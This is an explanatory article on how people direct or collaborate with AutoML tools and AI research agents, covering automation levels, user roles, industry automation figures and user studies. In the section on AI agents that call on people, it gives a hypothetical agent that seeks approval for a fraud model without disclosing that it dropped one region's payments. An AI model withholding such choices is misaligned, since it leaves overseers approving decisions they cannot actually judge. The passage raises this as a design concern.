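# Directing or working alongside automated machine-learning systems: human roles, control panels and mutual adaptation

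## How machine-learning development is automated

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. For example, a bank that wants to catch fraudulent payments collects past payments, marks the fraudulent ones, and runs a training procedure that finds patterns distinguishing them from the rest. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes in a new payment and returns a prediction. For most of the field's history, specialists built such models largely by hand, writing the code, trying variants and comparing their scores.

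Software now does much of the work of developing machine-learning models. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, chooses and tunes models, and sometimes prepares data, with little human effort. A research agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that plans, codes, runs and reports machine-learning experiments over many steps. People still start these systems, set their goals and use the results. How people and these systems should work together is now its own research subject, drawing on older studies of how people supervise machines and use interfaces.

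### The stages of building a model

*The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems* (Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys, 2022) divides machine-learning development into five stages. For a bank building a fraud detector, the first stage is problem formulation, in which someone decides what the model should predict and whether missing a fraud is worse than blocking an honest customer. The second is data engineering, in which the team gathers, cleans and reshapes the records. In model development, the team picks a kind of model, trains it and tests it on payments not used in training. Deployment puts the model into the payment system. The last stage is monitoring and maintenance, which is needed because fraudsters change their habits and the model may stop working within months.

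Academic AutoML research has concentrated on model development, and Khuat and colleagues expect problem formulation to be the last stage that still needs people.

Model development involves two kinds of numbers. Training adjusts the first kind, the model's parameters, by itself. The second kind, the hyperparameters or simply settings, must have values before training begins. The learning rate is the best-known example. Training works by measuring the model's error, working out how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then moving every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate fixes how far:

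new value = old value − learning rate × slope of the error

A toy model with a single parameter *w* and error (*w* − 3)² performs best when *w* is 3. If training starts at 0, where the slope is −6, a learning rate of 0.1 moves *w* to 0.6, and each later step covers a fifth of the remaining distance. A rate of 0.5 reaches 3 in one step. At a rate of 1.0, *w* overshoots to 6, returns to 0 and keeps alternating between the two. At any higher rate, *w* moves further from 3 with every step. Practitioners can't calculate the right rate for a real model this way, so they find it by trial. They also have to choose the number of layers, the batch size (how much data the model processes before each update) and many other settings, and changing one often shifts the best value of another.

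### An AutoML run

AutoML systems do this trial and error automatically. The user supplies the data and a search space, which is the set of models and settings that the system may try. For example, a search space might include decision-tree models of various sizes and neural networks with learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1. Many tools come with a ready-made search space. The user also chooses a score to optimise, such as the share of payments held back from training that the model classifies correctly, and a budget in hours or number of trials. The system then picks a configuration from the search space, trains a model with it, records the score and repeats the process until the budget runs out. It returns the best model it found or a combination of several good ones.

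If λ is a configuration, Λ the search space and *V*(λ) the error on held-back data after training with λ, the system looks for the λ in Λ that minimises *V*(λ). Each evaluation of *V* requires a training run, so the search method matters. Grid search tries all combinations of a few values per setting; with five settings and ten values each, it needs 100,000 runs. Random search draws combinations at random. Neither method uses the results of earlier trials. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to those results, predicts a score and a margin of uncertainty for each untried configuration, and picks one that looks either promising or informative. Multi-fidelity methods reduce computation by training many configurations briefly or on a small slice of the data, then fully training only the ones that do well.

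According to Lindauer and Tornede's *Rethinking AutoML*, such methods can be orders of magnitude more efficient than grid or random search, yet many practitioners kept using the older methods or tuned by hand. Lindauer and Tornede build AutoML tools themselves, and much of their explanation criticizes their own community. In the typical run they describe, data scientists feed in their data, start the search and wait for minutes or days, with no intermediate results and no way to step in when the search goes wrong. They may end up with a model that is no use to them, and even a good one is hard to justify to a manager when nobody can tell why the system chose it. People who train neural networks by hand would not accept this, because they are used to watching the error curve during training and changing or stopping a run that looks bad.

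AutoML tools also cover little of a data scientist's job. Lindauer and Tornede cite a 2020 industry survey in which data preprocessing and model selection took up only about 11% of a data scientist's time. Data engineering, especially data cleansing, took the most time, and AutoML tools offered little help with it.

Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, generalised these complaints, arguing that AutoML research has mostly optimised predictive performance and search speed and has neglected users, who want different things. A biologist with no training in machine learning wants to state a goal and some domain knowledge, and to understand the final model. Data scientists like to hand over the tedious tuning but keep control of the process. Researchers who invent new learning methods need full control, and often care more about which setting made the difference than about the model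 itself. A push-button system that returns one design serves none of them especially well. It also relies on users being able to specify everything they want in advance, but they tend to discover a constraint, such as a limit on how slow the model may be or a need for it to be explainable, only after seeing a result that violates it.

This last point seems the strongest part of the case, because even a better search algorithm will return the wrong model if it optimises the wrong score. Lindauer and colleagues concede that a more interactive tool takes up human time, but argue that combining human expertise with systematic search will save enough time to make up for it. Whether this prediction holds presumably depends on how often the user knows something that the search does not already use. Both camps could accept Khuat and colleagues' view that automation should remove the need for people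 to take part but leave them the option.

### A research agent's loop

A research agent can write new code, so unlike an AutoML system, it is not limited to a search space that someone defined. The simplest well-known example is autoresearch, which the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. It runs on a single graphics processor and consists of little more than three files. The first prepares the data and contains the scoring code, and the agent may not change it. The second contains a small language model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it, including the architecture, the learning rates and the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters). The third, program.md, contains instructions in ordinary English and is the only file the human is meant to write.

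The agent reads the instructions and the current training code, makes a change, and trains the model for exactly five minutes. The scoring code then computes validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not see in training. A lower score is better, and because the measure does not depend on how the model splits text into units, the agent can compare quite different designs. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it in the next attempt; otherwise, it discards the change. It repeats this cycle about 12 times an hour, or roughly 100 times a night.

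Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* reproduces a published log of 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. Some of the kept changes altered the model's structure, for instance by reducing how much preceding text certain layers can use. Others were changes that an AutoML system might have found, such as raising the learning rate of the model's output layer from 0.004 to 0.008 and that of its input layer from 0.6 to 0.8.

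It also halved the batch size, from about 524,000 units of text to 262,000, to get more steps, according to the log. Smaller batches allow more updates within five minutes. The gain is real under the loop's rules, but it comes partly from fitting the training into five minutes, so a team planning to train for a week could not assume that it would carry over. Two trainings of the same code can also give slightly different scores when their random starting points differ, so a loop that keeps every improvement will occasionally keep a change that scored better only by chance. Repeating the winning runs would catch most such cases but would leave time for fewer experiments per night.

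Autoresearch has all the parts of an AutoML run: a score, a budget per trial, and a method for proposing the next attempt. But its user writes a page of advice to a system that comes up with the options itself, whereas the user of an AutoML tool specifies the set of options.

### How far automation has gone inside AI companies

Autoresearch is a small demonstration. The companies that build the largest models run agents on their own research at a much larger scale, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes how coding at the company has changed. Staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then began pasting in snippets from chatbots. From 2025 agents edited whole files, and now they run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

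Code is the easiest part of the work to measure. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and corrects a rumour that misreported the figure as a share of staff. The share of code is weak evidence of who made the decisions, because an engineer may ask for a particular experiment, read the result and drop the idea without typing any of the code.

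Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic had its own models rate pieces of work on a scale of AI involvement developed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. Soni (2026), in the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, dates the 1% baseline to March and adds that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and operated fully autonomously in none of it. The 26% therefore describes work that Claude led under human supervision. The figure depends on where the raters drew the line between leading and collaborating, which is harder to determine than a count of merged code, so the steep rise over half a year is probably more informative than the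 exact level.

Anthropic also tested Claude on the smaller decisions that make up research. It compared the next step Claude would have taken at difficult points in real research sessions with the step the human researcher chose. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

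METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

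OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June the agents' total was still below the humans', according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026). In September, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", which *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents still perform unevenly, passing 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

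With agents doing this much, people's time has become the scarce resource. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one moment in August. The company screens each action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion of these decisions that month, too many for staff to make by hand, and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now spend time building tools to keep track of their agents instead.

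This raises two questions, for a lone user of autoresearch as much as for a company with thousands of agents. The first is who decides what during a run. A user who writes program.md in the evening and reads the log the next morning acts as a commander, while one who checks in every hour and suggests the next experiment is closer to a co-pilot. The same person may want to be a commander for learning rates and a co-pilot for choosing the problem. The second question is who should adapt to whom. Users could learn how to write for the system and when to distrust it, the system could learn its users' aims and habits, or each could adjust to the other as they work together.

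## How authority is divided between person and system

Writers on AI use the word "co-pilot" for two opposite arrangements. In most product names, the AI is the co-pilot and the user is the pilot. Sellen and Horvitz defend this usage in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*. Their AI co-pilot can converse fluently, take some initiative and act as a backup, but the pilot makes the critical decisions, assigns and withdraws the co-pilot's duties, and has final responsibility. The word can also describe a person who assists while the agent leads, such as an autoresearch user who checks in every hour with a suggestion.

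A commander is a person who sets the goal and limits, leaves the steps to the system and judges the result. A co-pilot, human or AI, shares the work as it happens. Neither term specifies who has the final say. Some human co-pilots can stop the agent at any time, while others can only send it comments. A commander who forgot to set a spending limit may be unable to control costs until the run ends.

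### The case for a human pilot

Sellen and Horvitz want people to keep ultimate control, and much of their case concerns blame. They cite Madeleine Elish, who found that when complex automated systems fail, people tend to take the blame even if the design was poor. People who will be held responsible for an outcome should have the authority to change it. The person also understands more of the situation than the system, whose knowledge covers only part of the task. Drawing on aviation, Sellen and Horvitz add that people who only watch a machine tend to lose attention and skill.

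Sellen and Horvitz admit that human oversight does not always lead to better results, and that machines may be more accurate at some prediction and diagnosis tasks. So their case for human control of a learning rate has to be that somebody must answer for the model, not that humans pick better learning rates. That argument is much stronger for decisions that affect other people, such as how many honest customers a fraud detector may block, than for settings that only affect a score. They seem to accept this, since they would allow automation without detailed oversight where the stakes are low and people understand the AI's behaviour well.

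The argument from blame also has a weakness, because final authority protects people only if they can use it in practice. A company can give an employee formal control over an agent but too little time or information to use it. The employee then takes the blame for decisions they could not really have changed, which is the outcome Elish warned about.

### Scales of automation

Engineers faced a similar problem with underwater vehicles in the 1970s. Fully autonomous undersea robots were not available, so the practical question was how much a computer should help a human operator on the surface. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later restated in more general terms. In simplified wording,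 the levels are:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
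| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is important because at level 6 the computer goes ahead if the person doesn't respond, whereas at level 5 it does nothing. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns about the computer's decisions.

A single level of automation describes a whole system poorly, because a system may do one part of a job alone and leave another entirely to people. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer picks a level for each. In their summary of the model in *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) say the choice should depend on how automation affects human performance, how reliable it is, and what harm its actions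 could cause. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes the human work it doesn't replace and can give the operator new coordination to do.

Suppose a data scientist at a bank has a budget of 200 training runs to tune a fraud detector. The four functions might divide like this:

- **Acquiring information.** The data scientist chooses which past payments to hold back for testing, because they know that one branch labelled its frauds badly for a year. The system records the score and error curve of every run.
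- **Analysing it.** The system uses Bayesian optimisation to judge which untried configurations look promising. Hardly anyone could do this by hand.
- **Selecting an action.** After every 20 runs, the system proposes five directions for the search. The data scientist strikes out two that would make the detector too slow for live payments and adds one of their own.
- **Carrying it out.** The system starts the runs, restarts any that crash, stops at the budget and reports afterwards.

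This data scientist is a commander for running the experiments and has an AI co-pilot for choosing them. An average level for the whole job would describe neither relationship. The four functions are also a little coarse, because choosing the next experiment and choosing the model that goes into the payment system both count as selecting an action. A bad experiment wastes one of 200 runs, while a bad final model may block thousands of customers. It would therefore make sense to automate most of the choice of experiments and very little of the choice of final model.

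For AutoML, Lee and colleagues reduced the levels to three modes in 2019. In user-driven mode, the user specifies the next configuration to try. In cruise-control mode, the user points the system to a set of configurations to explore. In autopilot mode, the system chooses the configurations itself. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland thought that most automation in data science should work like cruise control, but the tools they saw in 2021 tended to switch between the user-driven and autopilot modes. Autoresearch runs in cruise-control mode if the user gives it a direction, such as "try changes to the optimiser first", and in autopilot mode if the user writes only "lower the score".

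The scales describe systems better than they predict how people will behave with them. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a review of the evidence by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agreed that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex real systems, and that the gap between prediction and observation is frustrating. They wanted researchers to move from constrained, artificial tests to the problems of real operating environments. Designers still use the scales. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for work shared between programmers and AI, and matches each to a range on the 1978 scale.

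### Direct manipulation against interface agents

Levels of automation do not specify what the person's share of the work should feel like. Two computer scientists debated this publicly in 1997 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in an event announced in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997). Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland argued for direct manipulation, in which users see the objects they are working on, act on them by pointing or dragging, and see the effect immediately. Each action is small and reversible. Shneiderman thought that such interfaces let people understand, predict and control the computer, and keep responsibility with the user. In his view, an agent that acts by itself puts these benefits at risk.

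Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for interface agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf without waiting for a command. Her most persuasive point was that people don't want to do some jobs themselves, however good the interface. A driver with perfect controls for repairing an engine might still prefer to leave the job to a mechanic.

In AutoML, Shneiderman's approach might produce a chart of every model tried so far, with a slider for the maximum response time. Moving the slider would instantly remove the models that are too slow. Maes's approach might produce an agent that detects that the user is rejecting slow models and stops proposing them. The slider is easier to trust, because the user knows exactly which rule it applies. The agent saves the user effort, but it could infer the wrong rule. The user may have rejected those models because they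 were hard to explain, not because they were slow.

These positions are largely compatible, since a user can hand over a task and still want a clear display for checking and correcting the work. Horvitz, who later co-wrote the essay on AI co-pilots, made this case in 1999 in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, a meeting-scheduling program that combined automated services with direct manipulation. In a mixed-initiative design, either the person or the system may start an action, and the system must determine when acting is worth interrupting the user.

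The remaining dispute is mostly about scale. Direct manipulation works well when a person can look at everything that matters. It doesn't help much with 100 experiments a night, let alone with the tens of thousands of agents working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. But Shneiderman's requirements can still guide the design of an agent. For example, autoresearch works incrementally and discards the changes that fail, so its work is largely reversible, even though nobody watches the effects as they happen.

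### Roles for the users of agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five levels for present-day agents, each named after the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same agent and a single request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the report and does the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a document on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks; in the example, the agent reads the reports and the user analyses the data. The user can take over any of the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can comment, pause it or request changes, but may be unable to edit its work directly. At level 4 the user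 is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it needs something such as a password or a sign-off on an important action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues place products such as Microsoft Copilot at level 1, so a "copilot" on their scale is an AI with very little authority. A human co-pilot to a leading agent is closest to their "consultant", and a commander is closest to their "approver". Other scales give the same names to the other party. In one that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the consultant is an AI that does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it. A manager who asks for "a consultant-level agent" could therefore get an agent that waits for instructions or one that runs the project.

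Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what an agent can do. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended on a simple task. This distinction is useful because it means people need not give up control as models improve. It also helps with comparing products, because two agents with the same model and tools can give their users very different amounts of control.

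The proposed test of autonomy fits this claim less well. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. But an agent that fails alone because it is weak would get a low autonomy level even if its developer had designed it never to consult anyone. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs, so a developer would still have to report separately how much control the design gives the user.

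Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that people who approve a long series of requests may stop reading them. They add that an agent that can do something dangerous after one careless click may be about as risky as one that needs no click. Risk managers have nevertheless begun to use the roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts all five to grade agents that organisations build for their own use, and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

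### An AI that calls on people

In all of these schemes, a person makes a request and then decides how much to hand over. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reverses this arrangement by letting an AI agent call on people much as agents already call on outside software, such as a search engine or a calculator. The agent breaks the task into parts, tracks progress and asks a person for input when that person has something it lacks. This may be a capability such as creative judgement, information such as a private preference, or the authority to approve a decision.

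Tang and colleagues cite as motivation a meta-analysis in which combining humans and AI tended to hurt performance on tasks where the AI alone was better than the human. They suspect this happens partly because people are left to coordinate the work.

An experiment tested this with 32 participants aged 21 to 35, after excluding one other person because of system errors. Half planned trips under a budget and other constraints, and half wrote story outlines. Each participant did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with the Human Tool system and one with an ordinary assistant, where the person led and called on the AI. Both systems used GPT-4o. In travel planning, average accuracy was 86.7% with Human Tool and 72.7% with the ordinary assistant. Story outlines written with Human Tool scored 68.4, against 58.6 with the ordinary assistant, when graded by a language model, and human raters also preferred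 them more often. Participants reported less mental effort with Human Tool in the writing task, but the reduction in travel planning was not statistically significant.

This is decent evidence that people can benefit from an AI that organises short tasks, but weaker evidence that the AI's leadership caused the benefit. The AI that could call on people also had a profile of each user, taken from a questionnaire, and detailed instructions on how to question, guide and encourage them. A system that asked equally good questions while leaving the user in charge might have done just as well. The tasks were also far smaller than a machine-learning project, and a bad travel plan in the experiment had no consequences for anyone.

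The more serious objection is about responsibility. Tang and colleagues say that "tool" describes how the work is coordinated and does not reduce human authority, and their system records which decisions need a person's approval. However, the AI decides when one of those decisions has come up. For example, an agent building the fraud detector could ask the data scientist to approve the final model without mentioning that it dropped all payments from one region because the records were messy. The data scientist would have formally approved the model without any say in the choice that mattered most. Some participants in the experiment said they felt "carried along" by the system's guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding light checkpoints to make the user's control more explicit. That would help, provided that people, not the agent, decide where the checkpoints go.

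### What data workers want

Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed 29 people about AutoML in their organisations, 17 of them analysts and 12 managers. Eight were active users, ten were experimenting with it, and 11 knew the technology but had no plans to use it. How much automation people wanted depended a good deal on their expertise. One manager said that experts in statistics or computer science "want everything to be customizable", while people with less training preferred more automation. Experts were still happy to use automation for routine work and for quick prototypes to find out whether a project was worth pursuing.

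The people who rely most on the autopilot are the least able to notice when it goes wrong, which worried several interviewees. One compared building models without understanding them to handing a child a loaded gun, and wanted to restrict AutoML to data scientists. Another pointed out that the experts were nearly always busy with bigger problems, so the realistic alternative to an analyst's rough prediction was no prediction. Both have a point, and whether to restrict AutoML probably depends on what the prediction is for. A rough forecast used to start a conversation with a client is much less dangerous than an automatic decision about a loan.

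Crisan and Fiore-Gartland used the interviews to chart the desired level of automation for eight steps of data science, from prototyping to acting on the results. The levels are their own judgments, based on what interviewees told them, and they say the chart needs further validation. They found their interviewees partly through earlier studies and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent data workers in general.

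A larger survey had similar results. In *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed data science workers at a multinational IT company. The paper reports 217 participants in its abstract and 239 respondents in its introduction. The survey covered six job roles, ten stages of a project and five levels of automation, from none to full. The level respondents wanted varied significantly with the project stage and their role, and Wang and colleagues concluded that users' needs did not justify automating the whole process.

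The survey supports giving users separate controls for separate stages, as the four functions would suggest. It does not show that full automation produces worse models, because the respondents were professionals whose own work was under discussion, and they answered years before agents could run experiments overnight on their own. Khuat and colleagues went further and predicted that humans are unlikely ever to give up supervisory oversight, even if the relationship becomes more collaborative.

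### Switching roles during a task

People working with an AI may not choose the roles they say they prefer. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied eight members of a chess club who each played with an AI teammate. Before every turn, the player chose a role. As the "brain", the player named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the AI chose the move. As the "hand", the player let the AI name the type and then chose the move. Only three of the eight played the roles they had said beforehand they would prefer.

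The researchers analysed 381 choices, split almost evenly between the roles of hand and brain, and found 133 switches. Players often became the hand, letting the AI narrow the options, when they had too many or did not know what to do. They often became the brain, keeping the broader choice for themselves, when they wanted to protect a valuable piece or avoid a blunder.

Moves after a switch were slightly worse, by about a tenth of a pawn on average according to a chess engine. This doesn't show that switching caused the difference, since players also tended to switch in more critical positions, where good moves may be harder to find. Choosing a role also took effort, because players had to think about how the turn would go under each role as well as about the board. Nargund and colleagues suspect that this effort discouraged players from switching more often, and suggest sensible defaults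 and occasional prompts instead of a constant choice.

They also trained a model to predict switches from eye movements, facial expressions and the state of the game. Its best accuracy was 64.7%. Always predicting "no switch" would have been right on about 65% of turns, although the comparison is rough because the model made a prediction every second rather than once per turn. A system that handed over control based on such signals would be wrong too often for people to welcome it.

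Designers working with a visible agent switched in more varied ways. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cleo, an agent that edits web page designs on the same canvas as its user. An earlier version could not tell the user's changes from its own and sometimes undid them. Cleo tracks who changed what and updates its plan when the user's edits call for it.

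Ten people with professional design experience used the agent Cleo for two tasks and explained their behaviour the next day while watching recordings. Son and colleagues analysed 214 turns, each consisting of a request and everything the agent did in response. The designers left the agent alone at some point in 70.1% of turns and watched it without intervening in 68.7%. They worked alongside it in 31.8%, gave it new instructions in 28.5% and stopped it in 8.9%. These categories overlap because a designer could start a task, do something else, come back to watch and then fix a button in a single turn. In 31.3% of turns, the designer only left the agent to work.

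Neither study involved machine-learning work. Chess and page design are unusually easy to follow because the whole board or canvas is visible and every change appears immediately. A training run may take hours and show little more than a curve, so its user has less reason to watch and fewer obvious moments to join in. The designers who used Cleo could work alongside the agent partly because Son and colleagues had built it to allow that. The study did not test whether working this way improved the designs.

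The reasons designers gave for switching seem more likely to carry over. They left Cleo alone when their own work was clearly more important, and came back as that work became less urgent. They intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, when its work got worse, or when something half-finished gave them an idea. Designers who did not yet know what Cleo could do often watched from start to finish without intervening, even when they saw a reason to, because they wanted to see how well it worked alone. Someone with a new research agent could do the same on a few short runs before leaving it to work overnight.

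## Giving direction before a run starts

Anyone who leaves a system running overnight has to give most of their direction in advance. Users of AutoML tools can limit the search space or tell the system which settings they expect to work well. Some newer tools let them explain the goal in conversation, and research agents take written instructions. In every case users give this direction before seeing any results, so it matters what happens when they are wrong.

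### Narrowing the search space

Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML at work, between October 2019 and March 2020. Each interview lasted about an hour and centred on one project, such as detecting payment fraud or predicting how patients respond to a drug. Interviewees had five years of machine-learning experience on average, and only two were novices. Nine of the 16 came through the researchers' personal connections. The study is therefore better evidence of how experienced users work with these tools than of how common each practice is.

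The interviewees usually guided a search by listing the models and settings the tool should include or leave out. This saves a lot of computation. In a grid search over five settings with ten values each, fixing two settings cuts the runs from 100,000 to 1,000. Narrowing the search can also improve the result, because a search with a limited budget covers a small space more thoroughly. One interviewee, a biomedical researcher, found that the tool kept building very complicated models for a simple problem. The researcher restricted it to elastic net, a fairly simple linear method, and got a better model.

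The tools accepted this kind of guidance only once, at the start. Users who wanted to refine the search space had to launch a new run and keep track of the earlier results themselves. One complained that each new search started from scratch, with nothing learned from the previous ones. A data scientist at a travel company repeated runs deliberately, using a quick first run to see which columns of the data mattered, then dropping the rest, building some new columns by hand, and running the tool again. Xin and colleagues wanted future tools to support this directly, with a summary of all earlier rounds and an easy way to mark out the next region to search.

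Restricting the search by hand can exclude the best model, and the user would not be able to tell from the results. The biomedical researcher who gained from restricting the tool also said that, on other occasions, it had found models they would never have tried and that beat the conventional choices. A search space based on the researcher's habits would have missed those models. We can't tell from the interviews whether restriction helps more often than it hurts, because Xin and colleagues did not compare restricted and unrestricted searches on the same problems.

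### Stating a belief about good settings

Users often have a rough idea of where a good setting lies. For example, many people who use Adam, a popular training procedure, know that its best learning rate is often near 0.001. *πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) lets users give the system this knowledge as a preference that evidence can override. The user supplies a prior, a probability distribution that is high where they expect the best setting to be and low elsewhere, but never zero.

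The method is a small change to Bayesian optimisation. For each candidate setting, Bayesian optimisation combines its prediction and margin of uncertainty into a single value, then tries the candidate with the highest value. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, with any failure to beat that result counted as zero.

Suppose the best error so far is 5%. Candidate A will almost certainly reach 4.9%, so its expected improvement is 0.1 percentage points. Candidate B's predicted error is worse, at 5.5%, but the prediction is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of one point. B therefore has a fair chance of doing much better than 5%. Its expected improvement is about 0.2 points, so the system tries B.

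πBO multiplies this value by the user's prior, raised to a power that shrinks as the run goes on:

adjusted value = expected improvement × prior^(β/*n*)

Here *n* is the trial number and β expresses how much the user trusts their own belief. Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of trials, which gives 10 for a run of 100. The user then effectively dictates the first few trials but has little influence on the last ones. If two settings have the same expected improvement but the user considers one four times as likely to be the best, that setting has a more than millionfold advantage at trial 1, where the exponent is 10. Its advantage falls to fourfold at trial 10, where the exponent is 1, then to twofold at trial 20 and about 1.15-fold at trial 100.

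A user who is wrong therefore wastes the early trials. The search then moves away from the region they favoured, partly because the exponent shrinks and partly because the bad results lower the expected improvement of nearby settings. Hvarfner and colleagues tested this on three problems by placing a narrow prior in the worst part of the search space, with 20 runs of 100 trials each. πBO recovered to about the same result as ordinary Bayesian optimisation. With priors that pointed towards the right region, its remaining error stayed lower throughout, in some cases by a factor of ten.

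There is also a proven limit on the damage a wrong prior can do. Under standard assumptions, the worst-case loss at trial *n* is at most (highest prior ÷ lowest prior)^(β/*n*) times the loss without a prior. If the user never considers any setting more than four times likelier than another, this factor is only about 1.15 at trial 100. If the ratio is a million to one, it is still about 4. A wrong belief therefore does little harm if it is vague, but can hold the search back for a long time if it is narrow. A prior of exactly zero would rule a setting out permanently, so the method does not allow it.

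Good priors can save a lot of computation. On one image-classification task, πBO did better after four trials than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did after 50. But Hvarfner and colleagues took the prior from publicly available default settings, which other people had already tuned. They did not ask practitioners for their own beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show how useful those beliefs would be.

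They acknowledge that a user who sets β too high for the length of the run may get improvements only in the region they already favoured. Such a user might never learn that a better region existed. Xin and colleagues had hoped for a tool that would treat human guidance as a strong prior and also nudge people towards promising areas they had overlooked. πBO does only the first. It corrects the search but doesn't show users that their belief was mistaken, so they may start the next project with the same belief.

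### Explaining the goal in conversation

People with no background in machine learning have no beliefs about learning rates to contribute, and may struggle even to specify what the model should predict. *CoAutoML* (Starkova and Howley, 2026) presents a tool for them built around a chat assistant. The user uploads a table of data, and the system writes a few assumptions about each column for the user to correct. The user then enters at least two test cases, such as the size and location of a house with the price they would expect. From these, the system works out what to predict, which columns to use and how to score the model, and asks the user to confirm. An existing AutoML tool trains the model, and the screen shows its prediction for each test case beside the user's answer.

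Starkova and Howley tested CoAutoML with 16 self-described novices, three of whom had some programming experience. Before seeing it, the participants filled in a form with the information the underlying AutoML tool needs, such as the input data, the objective and the evaluation metric. None of them named the right metric, and most of their descriptions of the data were too vague to use. After a five-minute video, each participant used CoAutoML on one of four tasks: two on house prices, one on flower species and one on students' grades. Starkova and Howley recorded how long participants took, what they entered and how well the models scored, then gave each participant a ten-item questionnaire and a short interview.

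Half of the participants had a first model within about ten minutes of uploading the data. One never got a model because of a system error. Participants rated their confidence in doing machine-learning tasks with the tool on their own at a median of 6 out of 7.

The study did not test whether this confidence matched the correctness of the participants' models, and there are reasons to doubt that it did. All the flower models were perfectly accurate, but that is an easy dataset. In the grades task, the four participants who set up the problem as intended got models that were right only 39% of the time on average. The fifth, one of the three with programming experience, had the system predict a numerical exam score instead of a letter grade. Three participants also mistook the test cases for the data the model learned from.

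The test cases give users something concrete to check. One participant got little from the metrics but understood much more after seeing the expected and predicted results together. However, most participants entered only the required two cases, which are too few to tell a poor model from a decent one. If those cases resemble the rest of the data, a model with 39% accuracy will get both right about 15% of the time, and a model with 80% accuracy will get at least one wrong about 36% of the time.

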